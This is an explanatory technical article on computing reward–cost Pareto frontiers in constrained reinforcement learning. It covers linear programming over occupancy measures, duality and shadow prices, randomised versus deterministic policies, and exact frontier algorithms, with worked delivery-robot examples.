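# Computing reward–cost Pareto frontiers in constrained reinforcement learning

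## What is a reward–cost frontier, and what does computing one involve?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions that earns as much reward as possible. In many tasks, the same decisions also do some harm or use something up. A delivery robot passes closer to pedestrians when it hurries, and a wind turbine wears out sooner when it produces more power. Designers can record this harm or wear separately, as a cost, and set a limit on it. A higher limit usually allows more reward. The reward–cost frontier is the curve that gives, for each cost limit, the highest reward that any way of behaving could earn within that limit. Computing the frontier means finding this curve, or a good approximation to it, together with a way of behaving that reaches each point.

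### The constrained decision problem

Such a task is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. At each step the process is in some state, which for the robot might include its position, its battery charge and the people nearby. The agent chooses an action and receives a numerical reward, and the process moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, while a randomised policy chooses at random, either among actions at each step or among several policies at the start. An episode is one complete run, such as one delivery.

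Two episodes under the same policy can turn out differently by chance, so researchers judge a policy by its expected total reward, the average over all the episodes it could produce. If a task has no natural end, the sum of rewards may grow without bound. The common remedy is discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps from now counts as 7.29. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, describe both the discounted sum and the undiscounted sum over a fixed number of steps. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, use a third convention, the long-run average per step.

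A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost to every step alongside the reward. Write J_R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π and J_C(π) for its expected total cost, each with whatever discounting the task calls for. The problem is then

maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

The number d is the cost budget. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes limiting cost this way as a prevalent approach to safe reinforcement learning, though researchers also express safety requirements in several other ways.

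The budget limits a policy's average cost, so a single run can exceed it. *Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 50/50 gamble that incurs cost C if the agent loses. The gamble adds at least C/2 to the policy's expected cost, whether the agent wins or loses. A robot with a budget of 2 may therefore follow a policy under which half of its deliveries cost nothing and the other half cost 4.

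A constraint also differs from an ordinary second objective. As Roijers and colleagues note, any policy that breaks a constraint ranks below every policy that keeps it, regardless of reward. Staying far below the budget does not improve a policy's ranking either. The frontier combines the two views by treating cost as an objective while the curve is being computed and as a constraint once someone has picked a point.

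### Dominance and the frontier

Suppose that a delivery robot has four routes, each a deterministic policy, with these expected totals:

| Route | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 12 |
| D | 4 | 9 |

One policy dominates another when it has at least as much reward and no more cost, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. None of the four routes dominates another, because each step up in cost, from A to B to D to C, also raises the reward, from 2 to 8 to 9 to 12. But B would dominate a fifth route with cost 4 and reward 7, since B has a lower cost and a higher reward, so there would be no reason to choose the fifth route.

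Now take every policy that the robot could follow, including those that draw a route at random, and plot its expected cost against its expected reward. The resulting collection of points is the achievable set. The frontier is its upper-left edge, the pairs from which neither quantity can improve without the other getting worse. As a function of the budget,

R*(d) = max { J_R(π) : J_C(π) ≤ d }.

If the robot must commit to one of its four routes, R*(0) is 2 and R*(2) is 8. R*(3) is still 8, since B remains the best route within the cost limit. R*(4) is 9 and R*(6) is 12. Letting the robot choose a route at random raises some of the values in between, which gives the true curve its shape.

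R*(d) never falls as d grows, because every policy that fits a small budget also fits a larger one, but it does stop rising. The robot still earns 12 with a budget of 10. The flat stretch beyond 6 is not part of the frontier, because C earns the same reward for less cost. In some tasks, no policy fits a very small budget, and R*(d) then has no finite value. This doesn't happen in the robot's task because route A has zero cost.

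The same curve appears under several names. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) treats the safety requirement as a second reward that must reach some minimum, and its "perturbation function" gives the best main reward for each minimum. This is R*(d) with the sign of the cost reversed. Luo and Pappas minimise several costs at once and regard the whole frontier, which they call the Pareto front, as the complete solution. Kurečka and colleagues count a reward–cost pair as achievable if some policy does at least that well on both quantities. This definition includes the region below and to the right of the curve but doesn't change the curve itself.

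### Why compute the whole curve?

A designer has to choose the budget d, which is hard to do well without knowing how it affects reward. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that practitioners often set the budget arbitrarily, without regard to how restrictive it is in the task. They trained simulated robots on navigation tasks with budgets of 10 and 25. In the Goal task, one common training method earned an average reward of 6.6 at the lower budget and 22.8 at the higher one (where its cost was 25.5, slightly over budget). In the Circle task, the same method earned 42.4 and 41.8. The extra 15 units of budget more than tripled the reward in Goal but produced no measurable gain in Circle. The tasks differ in the slope of the frontier, which is the shadow price of budget, and a designer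 can't determine that slope from one trained policy.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports a similar problem on a larger scale. It used the same cost budget of 20 for six tasks. In two of them, Push and Button, the reward of all four methods tested fell to near zero, so the results could not show which methods were better.

An engineer who tunes a reward function until the behaviour looks acceptable has in effect settled the trade-off. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) object to this because the search is semi-blind, so an acceptable result may be far from the best one, and because the decision belongs with the people who answer for the outcome, such as a government that manages a reservoir. They cite work on an industrial clutch that had to engage both quickly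 and smoothly. One study combined the two aims in a single reward and got acceptable results. A later study examined a range of trade-offs and found some better policies than the first.

Asking the decision makers for a formula in advance does not solve the problem either. Roijers and colleagues argue that people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose among actual alternatives, especially when the decision maker is a committee or legislature whose members disagree. A council may be unable to put a number on collisions per delivery but have little trouble choosing between routes B and C after seeing the figures for both. The right budget can also change after training. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that needs one budget on an empty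 highway and another in a crowded city.

Computing the whole curve is not always worthwhile. If a regulator has fixed the budget and is unlikely to revise it, one policy is enough, and Hayes and colleagues recommend single-policy methods when preferences are known and stable. They also warn that a full front can take too much computation to be practical and may contain many solutions of little value to the user. This is a reason to compute the curve only over budgets that someone might choose.

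### Asking by budget and asking by weight

There are two ways to compute a point on the frontier. One is to fix a budget d and look for the policy with the most reward whose cost stays within it. The other is to fix a penalty weight λ and look for the policy that maximises J_R(π) − λ J_C(π), with no limit on cost. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated robot tasks, explains the difference with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer can set the fine before training and accept the resulting collision rate, which fixes the weight, or set an acceptable collision rate and adjust the fine until the car meets it, which fixes the budget.

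With a weight of 0.5, the robot's route C has the highest score, 12 − 0.5 × 6 = 9. Routes B and D score 7 each, and A scores 2. With a weight of 2, B scores highest, with 4. With a weight of 4, A scores highest because every other route scores zero or less.

Weighting the cost by λ and subtracting it from the reward gives a single number that any ordinary reinforcement learning method can maximise. However, the designer cannot tell in advance what cost a given weight will lead to. Every weight between 1 and 3 selects route B, so doubling the weight may leave the route unchanged, whereas raising it from 0.9 to 1.1 moves the robot from route C to route B and cuts the cost from 6 to 2. Paternain and colleagues say that tuning the weights can be as hard as solving the reinforcement learning problem itself.

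A budget specifies the outcome people care about, but the training procedure must then find the right penalty. In the most common approach, it raises the penalty, called a multiplier, while the policy's cost is above the budget and lowers it while the cost is below. Paternain and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions and if policies can randomise, weights and budgets trace the same frontier. The robot example shows why the randomisation condition is needed. If the robot must commit to a single route, a budget of 4 selects route D, which none of the weights above selected.

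### The families of methods

When the model is small and its probabilities are known, the frontier can be computed exactly. Luo and Pappas turn the problem into a linear program whose unknowns are the long-run frequencies of each state and action. Kurečka and colleagues describe a recursion that works backwards from the end of the episode. For each situation, it keeps a list of cost–reward points instead of the single value an ordinary method would keep, and deletes any point that a mixture of the others dominates.

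Larger problems require learning from experience, and the simplest way to get a curve is to train repeatedly, with a different budget or weight each time. Each run produces a policy specialized for that setting, which contributes one point. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (2019) describes repeated runs over different preferences as the most common strategy for obtaining several policies. It also proposes an alternative, envelope Q-learning, in which a single network takes the weight as an input and estimates future reward and future cost separately, so that experience gathered under one weight can improve the estimates for the others.

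Another family of methods also trains one network, a conditioned policy, but lets the user specify the outcome directly. In *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022) label each step of a past episode with the totals the agent went on to collect and the number of steps remaining. The network learns to predict which action the agent took, given the state and those labels. After training, a user enters the desired totals, and the network outputs the actions that previously led to similar totals. Yao and colleagues condition on the budget instead. Their agents gather data under a few budgets, and the resulting policy is meant to obey budgets in between without further training.

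All of these methods can be judged by how much training the curve needs and how close it comes to the true one. Training can take a great deal of computation. Spoor and colleagues used 25 weights and ten random seeds on each of eight tasks, or 2,000 runs for the curves alone. Their whole study of 2,480 runs took about 57,000 processor core-hours.

A learned curve may fall well short of R*(d) because it consists of the policies that training happened to find. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) trained a standard multiplier method on a simulated racing task at budgets of 15, 25 and 35 to trace out its frontier, but tightening the budget only widened the gap between the budget and the cost the policy actually incurred. Nobody could have used the resulting curve to choose a budget, although the experiment ran a single seed and so is only weak evidence about the method in general.

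Methods that learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes face the added difficulty that those episodes do not directly reveal R*(d). *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a "reward frontier" as the highest reward among the recorded episodes with a given cost. This curve is easy to compute, but it describes individual episodes, some of them lucky, whereas R*(d) concerns averages over everything a policy might encounter. A recorded episode can therefore lie above or below R*(d).

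## What shape does the true frontier have?

In a model with finitely many states and actions, where policies may randomise, the frontier is a chain of straight segments that become less steep as the budget grows. Each corner is a deterministic policy, and each point between two corners is a mixture of the policies at either end. The slope of a segment is the extra reward gained from one more unit of budget. These facts follow quickly from how often a policy visits each state–action pair, but are hard to see from its action probabilities.

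### Occupancy measures and the linear programme

The occupancy measure of a policy π, written ρ(s, a), is the expected discounted number of times that the agent is in state s and takes action a:

ρ(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Let r(s, a) and c(s, a) be the reward and cost of taking action a in state s. The two totals are then

J_R(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a) and J_C(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a),

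summed over all state–action pairs. Paternain and colleagues multiply ρ by 1 − γ so that it adds up to 1, which changes only the scale.

Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure, because the agent can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere. With μ(s′) as the probability of starting in s′ and P(s′ | s, a) as the probability of moving there from s after action a, every state s′ must satisfy

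Σ_a ρ(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) ρ(s, a).

Adding these equations over all states shows that the table's entries sum to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) gives the equivalent equations for fixed-length episodes, with a separate table for each step and no discount.

The conversion also works in reverse. Any non-negative table that satisfies the equations is the occupancy measure of the policy that takes action a in state s with probability ρ(s, a) / Σ_{a′} ρ(s, a′), and does anything at all in states it never visits. A search over policies can therefore become a search over tables:

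maximise Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a) over ρ ≥ 0, subject to the equations above and Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d.

This is a linear programme, since the unknowns appear only in sums with fixed coefficients. It has one unknown for each state–action pair.

The totals are not linear in the action probabilities. Suppose a robot at a crossing either waits or crosses at each step, and never comes back once it has crossed. With γ = 0.9, a robot that always waits spends 10 discounted steps at the crossing, and one that crosses at once spends 1. The midpoint is 5.5, but a robot that chooses by tossing a fair coin at every step spends only 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5), about 1.8. Averaging the occupancy tables of the first two robots gives 5 for waiting and 0.5 for crossing, so a robot that crosses with probability 0.5/5.5, or 1 in 11, at each step spends 5.5 discounted steps there.

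### Why the curve is concave

If two tables satisfy the equations, so does any weighted average of them. Paternain and colleagues build their proof of concavity on this. Take two budgets, d₁ and d₂, and the best policy for each. Average their occupancy measures with weights w and 1 − w. The resulting policy costs at most w d₁ + (1 − w) d₂ and earns exactly w R*(d₁) + (1 − w) R*(d₂). The best policy at that intermediate budget must do at least as well, so

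R*(w d₁ + (1 − w) d₂) ≥ w R*(d₁) + (1 − w) R*(d₂).

A line segment between two points on the curve therefore never passes above it, and each further unit of budget adds no more reward than the one before. The proof also covers tasks with continuous states and actions, where the curve may bend smoothly.

In a finite model, the tables that satisfy the finitely many equations and inequalities form a polytope, a flat-sided shape with finitely many corners. Computing a cost and a reward from each table turns this polytope into a polygon, the achievable set. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) prove in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that, for discounted tasks, deterministic policies attain the corners of the achievable set, and the policies at neighbouring corners almost always differ in a single state. Their proof assumes that an episode can begin in any state. Luo and Pappas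 obtain the same geometry for long-run averages, and show that each point on an edge can be attained by a policy that randomises in only one state.

With one reward and one cost, the entire frontier consists of straight edges between neighbouring corners. For the delivery robot, the first edge runs from A (cost 0, reward 2) to B (cost 2, reward 8), with a slope of 3. The second runs from B to C (cost 6, reward 12), with a slope of 1. Route D (cost 4, reward 9) lies below the second edge, which has a reward of 10 at cost 4.

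To reach a budget that falls between two corners, Kurečka and colleagues mix the policies on either side, giving the more expensive one the probability

(d − c_low) / (c_high − c_low).

With a budget of 3, the robot should take C with probability (3 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 1/4 and B otherwise. Its expected cost is ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 6 = 3 and its expected reward is ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 12 = 9, one more than B alone.

### The slope as a shadow price

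Fix a number λ ≥ 0 and let h(λ) be the highest value of J_R(π) − λ J_C(π) over all policies. A policy that keeps within the budget d earns at most h(λ) + λ J_C(π), which is at most h(λ) + λd. Every λ therefore gives an upper bound on R*(d). On a plot of reward against cost, the bound is a straight line of slope λ that rests on top of the achievable set. For the robot with a budget of 3, four choices of λ give these bounds:

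| λ | Best route | h(λ) | Bound at d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | C | 9 | 10.5 |
| 1 | B or C | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | B | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | A | 2 | 14 |

The lowest bound is 9, which equals R*(3), and it occurs at λ = 1, the slope of the edge from B to C. The two values agree because the frontier is concave. At any budget inside the frontier's range, some straight line touches the curve and never goes below it. The slope of this line is the optimal multiplier.

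The multiplier λ is also the shadow price, because moving the budget slightly along an edge changes the best reward by λ per unit. An extra unit raises the best reward by 3 when the robot's budget is 1, and by nothing when the budget is 6 or more. A corner has two shadow prices. With a budget of 2, one more unit adds 1 to the best reward and one unit less removes 3, and any multiplier from 1 to 3 gives the correct bound of 8.

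The function h contains the same information as the frontier. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the best weighted value is convex and piecewise linear in the weights. For the robot, h(λ) is 12 − 6λ up to λ = 1, then 8 − 2λ up to λ = 3, and 2 after that. Each straight piece corresponds to a corner of the frontier (C, B and A, in that order), and each kink corresponds to an edge.

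### Zero duality gap and its conditions

The difference between the lowest such bound and R*(d) is the duality gap. Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded, the agent can use any randomised policy, and some policy has an expected cost strictly below the budget (Slater's condition). This result is useful because minimising the bound is a convex problem with one unknown per constraint, and computing the bound at a given λ is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

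For the robot, Slater's condition holds at every budget above zero. It fails at zero because no route has a negative cost, but λ = 3 still gives the right answer of 2. A linear programme with a finite optimum has no duality gap, so the condition is unnecessary for finite models.

Neural networks cannot represent every policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues consider networks that can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, adding up the differences over all actions. Small errors could in principle pile up over a long episode, but they show that the optimum of the dual problem for such networks falls short of R*(d) by at most

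(B₀ + λ_ε B) ε / (1 − γ).

Here B₀ and B are the largest possible reward and cost in one step, and λ_ε is the multiplier for a slightly tighter budget. The first term covers the error in reward. The second arises because the network's cost may also be off, so the designer has to hold back some budget, and each unit held back lowers the reward by λ_ε. The same error therefore loses more reward where the frontier is steep. With γ = 0.99, one-step rewards and costs of at most 1, a multiplier of 3 and ε = 0.01, the bound on the loss is 4, when total reward cannot exceed 100.

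The bound is less reassuring for the networks people usually train. As Paternain and colleagues acknowledge, most output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, so they can't approximate every policy. A network that outputs one average steering angle and a spread can't represent "left three times in four, otherwise right". The bound also assumes that the weighted problem can be solved. If training stops at a local optimum, there is a further error.

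In their own small experiment, an agent on a grid had to reach a goal by one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. When they solved the weighted problem exactly with a shortest-path algorithm, the gap effectively vanished. When they replaced the exact solution with a single learning step, the gap shrank more slowly, and their theory guarantees only that it ends up near zero. They then made the policy coarser by forcing the agent to treat neighbouring squares alike. The gap grew, and with the coarsest grouping the agent could not learn a successful policy.

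The result can fail even for unrestricted policies when the model is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where a transition probability can lie anywhere in a range and the policy must satisfy its constraint in the worst case. The duality gap is positive in this example and disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. This is probably because the worst model for a policy's reward need not be the worst model for its cost, so no single occupancy measure determines both. The straight-edged frontier therefore applies to tasks with fixed transition probabilities, even if the agent has not yet learned them.

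### What fixed weights miss

A zero gap means that some λ gives the correct best reward, but maximising J_R(π) − λ J_C(π) with that λ may not produce a policy that earns this reward within the budget. In the robot example, a designer could try a thousand values of λ and still see only routes A, B and C.

With a budget of 3, the correct weight is exactly 1, where B and C both score 6. Every mixture of the two also scores 6, so maximising the score does not single out the mixture with an expected cost of 3. An algorithm may return B, which leaves one unit of the budget unused, or C, which costs twice the budget. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) calls the belief that a fixed weight is enough the "scalarization fallacy". An ordinary decision problem always has a deterministic optimum, and standard methods tend to find it, but the best policy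 under a budget may have to randomise.

Roijers and colleagues point out that a finite set of policies can contain a best policy for every weight, even though infinitely many randomised policies may be optimal for some weight. They call this finite set a convex coverage set, and for the robot it consists of A, B and C. Once a sweep has found these corners, mixing them produces the edges with no further training.

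### What mixing means for a single episode

Suppose each route always costs its expected amount. A robot that mixes B and C for a budget of 3 then makes three quarters of its deliveries at a cost of 2 and one quarter at a cost of 6, so no single delivery costs 3. If the cost is wear on the motors, only the average matters and the mixture is a good choice. If a cost of 6 means passing dangerously close to pedestrians, a designer may find it unacceptable on any delivery, whatever the average.

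The timing of the draw also matters. If the robot draws a route before every delivery, its average cost settles near 3 over time. If the manufacturer draws once for each robot before shipping it, a quarter of the robots will run at a cost of 6 on every delivery. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to the usual guarantees for methods that adjust a multiplier during training. Those guarantees generally apply to a mixture of all the policies from training, so the constraint holds only on average over the draw, and any one policy may violate it badly. The user must also store all the policies.

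Randomising at each step avoids the separate draw and can change the spread of outcomes without changing the expected totals. In the crossing example, a robot spends an expected 5.5 discounted steps at the crossing whether it chooses between "always wait" and "cross at once" by a fair draw at the start or crosses with probability 1/11 at each step. But half the robots never cross with the initial draw, while all of them eventually cross when they randomise at each step.

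Lu and colleagues obtain a single randomised policy by adding a bonus for randomness, equal to a small number τ times the entropy of the action probabilities. Entropy is largest when all actions are equally likely. Each multiplier then has exactly one best policy, which changes gradually as the multiplier changes. In the robot example, with τ = 0.25 and a multiplier of about 1.07, the robot takes route B about 75% of the time, C about 25% and D less than 1%. The expected cost is 3 and the expected reward is 8.99, so the bonus lowers the reward by about 0.01. In a test with two actions, a standard multiplier method kept oscillating, while the version with the bonus settled on a policy with no measurable loss of reward or violation of the constraint. The policy still meets its budget only on average over episodes.

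### The frontier without randomisation

A designer may want to rule out random choices, for instance so that the robot behaves in service as it did in testing. If the robot must commit to one route, R*(d) is a step function that rises only at the costs of the four routes, and the frontier shrinks to the four points A, B, D and C.

Route D, the best single route for a budget of 4, now matters, yet no penalty weight selects it. D scores 9 − 4λ, which is at least B's score of 8 − 2λ only if λ is 0.5 or less, and at least C's score of 12 − 6λ only if λ is 1.5 or more. No λ satisfies both conditions. Roijers and colleagues describe the general case, in which some undominated policies lie below the line joining their neighbours. A sweep over weights misses all such policies, however closely spaced the weights are.

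The duality gap also returns when only deterministic policies are allowed. This restriction does not change h(λ), because a deterministic policy is always among the best for a given weight, so the bounds stay the same and the staircase lies below them. At a budget of 4, the lowest bound is 10 and the best route earns 9. At a budget of 5, the lowest bound is 11 and the best route still earns 9. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) attributes the difficulty to the non-convex set of occupancy measures of deterministic policies, where the average of two measures usually belongs to a policy that randomises.

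The same work proves that the gap closes in continuous spaces under non-atomicity, which roughly means that no single state has positive probability. A fixed rule can then use the state as its source of randomness instead of a coin flip. For example, a robot that starts each delivery from a slightly different position could take C from a quarter of the possible positions and B from the rest, which would still average a cost of 3. How much this helps a real robot depends on how finely its sensors and policy can distinguish the positions.

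### Carrying the multiplier in the state

With a single cost in a finite model, a heavy enough penalty always leads to a policy within the budget, if one exists, because it selects a policy with the lowest possible cost. Fixed weights can therefore satisfy the constraint, though they lose some reward. With two competing requirements, fixed weights can fail to satisfy both. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a patrol task that has three locations, R0, R1 and R2. The agent must move from R0 to R1 or R2, where it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time at each of R1 and R2, and should otherwise be at R0 as much as possible.

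The solution is to choose between the two available actions with equal probability everywhere, which gives each location a third of the time. If fixed weights replace the requirements, the agent earns 1 for each step at R0, λ₁ at R1 and λ₂ at R2. When both weights are below 1, it returns to R0 at every opportunity and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for R1 and R2. When λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, it stays at R1, and when λ₂ is above 1 and larger than λ₁, it stays at R2. The equal-probability policy maximizes the weighted reward only when both weights equal 1, and then every policy does, because the agent earns 1 at every location.

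This is consistent with the zero duality gap. With both weights at 1, every policy's weighted total is 1 per step. Subtracting the two required thirds gives a bound of 1/3, which is exactly the largest share of time the agent can spend at R0. The weights give the correct value but don't help find the policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the optimal policies are always among the best policies for the optimal multipliers, but here every policy is among the best. They expect such cases to be widespread, since constrained problems often have randomised solutions, while weighted ones always have a deterministic solution.

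Their remedy is to let the multiplier keep changing after training has finished. During training, the agent receives the multiplier as part of its state and learns a good response to every value of it. In use, it acts for a short stretch under the current multiplier, compares what it collected with what it needed, and updates. For a cost budget, the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost in the last stretch − d)),

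where η is a step size. The multiplier works as a memory of past overspending.

In the delivery robot example, this reaches an edge without any randomness. With a budget of 3 per delivery, η = 0.3 and a starting multiplier of 0, the robot takes C and overspends by 3, so λ rises to 0.9. Since λ is still below 1, the robot takes C again and λ rises to 1.8. Now B is best, and each delivery by B underspends by 1 and lowers λ by 0.3. After three of them λ is back at 0.9, and from then on the robot repeats a cycle of one delivery by C and three by B. The average cost is 3 and the average reward is 9, the same point on the frontier that the random mixture reaches. Every run of four deliveries in the cycle costs exactly 12, whereas random draws can produce several deliveries by C in a row.

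Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this procedure satisfies the constraints in the long run with probability 1, and that its average reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B is the largest amount by which a single step can miss its target. They assume that some policy satisfies the constraints with room to spare and that the measured averages are unbiased. For the robot, B is 3 and the guaranteed reward is 9 − 1.35 = 7.65, so the guarantee is conservative. A smaller step size tightens the guarantee but slows the multiplier's response.

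They also ran the patrol task with the common alternative, which keeps updating the policy and the multiplier together. This also met the requirements on average, but with long delays. In one run, the multiplier for R1 passed 1 at about the 382,000th stretch of experience, but the agent did not change its behaviour until about the 390,000th because it had to relearn what to do. With the multiplier in the state, the agent switched at once. In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square area, and all 100 test runs met all four requirements. Each run lasted 200,000 steps, which suits a guarantee that covers long-run averages but not short stretches. The user also cannot freeze the multiplier and keep the policy, because each fixed multiplier leads back to a corner.

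In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) add the accumulated violation to the state. Their penalty for a further violation starts at zero, grows with the amount already accumulated, and levels off at a fixed maximum, so the reward function never has to change during learning. For small models with unknown transition probabilities, they prove that both the lost reward and the total violation grow no faster than about the square root of the number of steps, so their averages per step shrink towards zero.

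Yu and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Sootla and colleagues, who also tracked spending in the state but imposed an infinite penalty once the agent exceeded its budget. That design aims to keep every run within budget, a stricter requirement that lowers the frontier. If each route always costs its expected amount, a delivery robot that may not spend more than 3 on any delivery can use only A and B, and its best reward is 8 instead of 9.

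## When can the frontier be computed exactly?

When the transition probabilities are known and a computer can list every state, a linear programme gives the exact value of R*(d) for one budget d. Solving it at many budgets gives exact points on the frontier, but may miss corners, or vertices, that lie between those points. Algorithms for the whole frontier therefore find the vertices directly.

### Walking from vertex to vertex

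The policies at neighbouring vertices almost always differ in a single state, so an algorithm that has found one vertex can find the next without searching every policy. Li and colleagues use this fact in a procedure for discounted tasks. It finds a first vertex by solving one ordinary decision problem with any positive weights. It then changes that vertex's policy in one state at a time, computes the cost and reward of each altered policy, and keeps the ones that adjoin the first vertex on the frontier. It repeats this from each new vertex until it finds no more.

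With one reward and one cost, the walk moves to the altered policy with the steepest slope, meaning the most reward gained per extra unit of cost. Suppose the delivery robot picks its route in a single state, the depot, and starts with route A (cost 0, reward 2). Switching to B gains 3 units of reward per extra unit of cost, compared with 1.75 for D and about 1.67 for C, so B is the next vertex. From B, switching to C gains 1 per unit and switching to D gains 0.5, so the walk goes to C and skips D. No route earns more reward than C, so the walk ends there.

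Taking the steepest step matters because other steps can leave the frontier. A and C are both vertices and differ in only one state, but the line between them has a reward of about 5.3 at a cost of 2, while B earns 8 at the same cost. Luo and Pappas state that the edge between two frontier policies that differ in one state always lies on the frontier. This is too strong as worded, because such policies are neighbours in the many-dimensional polytope of occupancy measures, and projecting that polytope onto cost and reward can leave the edge between them in the interior of the achievable set.

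The walk greatly reduces the amount of searching. A model with eight states and seven actions has 7⁸, or about 5.8 million, deterministic policies, but each policy has only 8 × 6 = 48 one-state alterations. Li and colleagues tested the walk on models with five or eight states, five to seven actions and three objectives, and compared the results with the frontier computed from all the undominated deterministic policies. The walk found every face of the true frontier in every case, while the running time of the exhaustive method grew exponentially with the number of actions. These tests confirm that the walk is correct, but the models are far too small to show how it would perform on a realistic task.

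A second cost makes the problem harder, because the frontier becomes a surface and a list of its vertices no longer determines it. In an example from Li and colleagues with four states, three actions and three objectives, one vertex connects to the rest of the frontier only along an edge, and none of the flat faces that meet at that vertex belong to the frontier. Their algorithm therefore tests each face by looking for strictly positive weights under which the whole face is optimal. If there are none, it tests the face's edges.

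For long-run averages, in finite models where every policy eventually settles into one recurring group of states, Luo and Pappas also give a formula for the randomisation that reaches a point between two neighbouring vertices. Let ν₁ and ν₂ be the fractions of time that the two policies spend in the state where they differ. To get b times the first policy's averages plus 1 − b times the second's, the agent should take the first policy's action there with probability

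α = bν₁ / (bν₁ + (1 − b)ν₂).

The two probabilities α and b differ because one action may keep the process away from the state for longer than the other. Suppose a careful trip returns the robot to the depot after 10 steps and a quick trip after 2, so ν₁ = 0.1 and ν₂ = 0.5. To reach the midpoint, the robot should choose the careful trip with probability 0.05/(0.05 + 0.25) = 1/6. It then makes five 2-step trips for each 10-step trip and spends equal time on both kinds. If it chose each trip with probability 1/2 instead, it would spend five sixths of its time on careful trips.

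Some problems have enough structure that the walk takes very little computation. Luo and Pappas apply their results to a sensor that observes a moving system and sends its estimates over an unreliable channel. Sending more often reduces the receiver's average error but uses more energy. The state is the number of steps since the last successful update, and earlier work had shown that the best policy for any fixed penalty per transmission is to send once that number reaches some threshold. The vertices are therefore threshold policies, and raising or lowering the threshold by one gives the next vertex in either direction. Luo and Pappas used this to trace the frontier for a pendulum-like robot without solving any decision problems. When 30% of transmissions got through, the same vertex was optimal for every penalty between 108.7 and 178.1.

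They then replaced the fixed penalty with one that rises steeply when the sensor transmits in around 60% of steps. Standard dynamic programming can't handle this penalty, because it depends on the average over the whole run and can't be split into a penalty for each step. But Luo and Pappas prove that if an overall score always gets worse when either average gets worse, the best policy still lies on the frontier and mixes at most two deterministic policies. With the steep penalty, the best point lay partway along an edge, so it required a mixture.

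### Working backwards with lists of outcomes

Convex hull value iteration works backwards like ordinary value iteration, but for each state it keeps a list of cost–reward points instead of only the best total the agent can still collect. Kurečka and colleagues trace its equations to work by Barrett and Narayanan in 2008. To update a state's list, the algorithm considers, for each action, every way of choosing one point from each possible next state's list. It averages the chosen points using the transition probabilities and adds the action's immediate cost and reward. It then pools the results for all actions and deletes any point that another point or a mixture of points dominates.

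Suppose the robot's last street is either clear or crowded. On a clear street, it can drive slowly (cost 0, reward 2) or fast (cost 1, reward 4). On a crowded one, driving slowly gives cost 0 and reward 1, and driving fast gives cost 4 and reward 5. One step earlier, the robot has two options. The main road has no cost, earns a reward of 1, and leads to a clear or a crowded street with equal probability. A short cut through a busy yard costs 1, earns 2, and always leads to a clear street. The backup produces six points:

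| Plan | Expected cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Main road, then always slow | 0 | 2.5 |
| Main road, then fast only if clear | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Main road, then fast only if crowded | 2 | 4.5 |
| Main road, then always fast | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Yard, then slow | 1 | 4 |
| Yard, then fast | 2 | 6 |

The second row, for example, has a cost of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 and a reward of 1 + ½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 3.5. The last plan dominates the third and fourth. The fifth has a reward of 4 at cost 1, which is below the reward of about 4.33 at that cost on the line between the second and last plans. The remaining three points, (0, 2.5), (0.5, 3.5) and (2, 6), are the exact frontier from this state.

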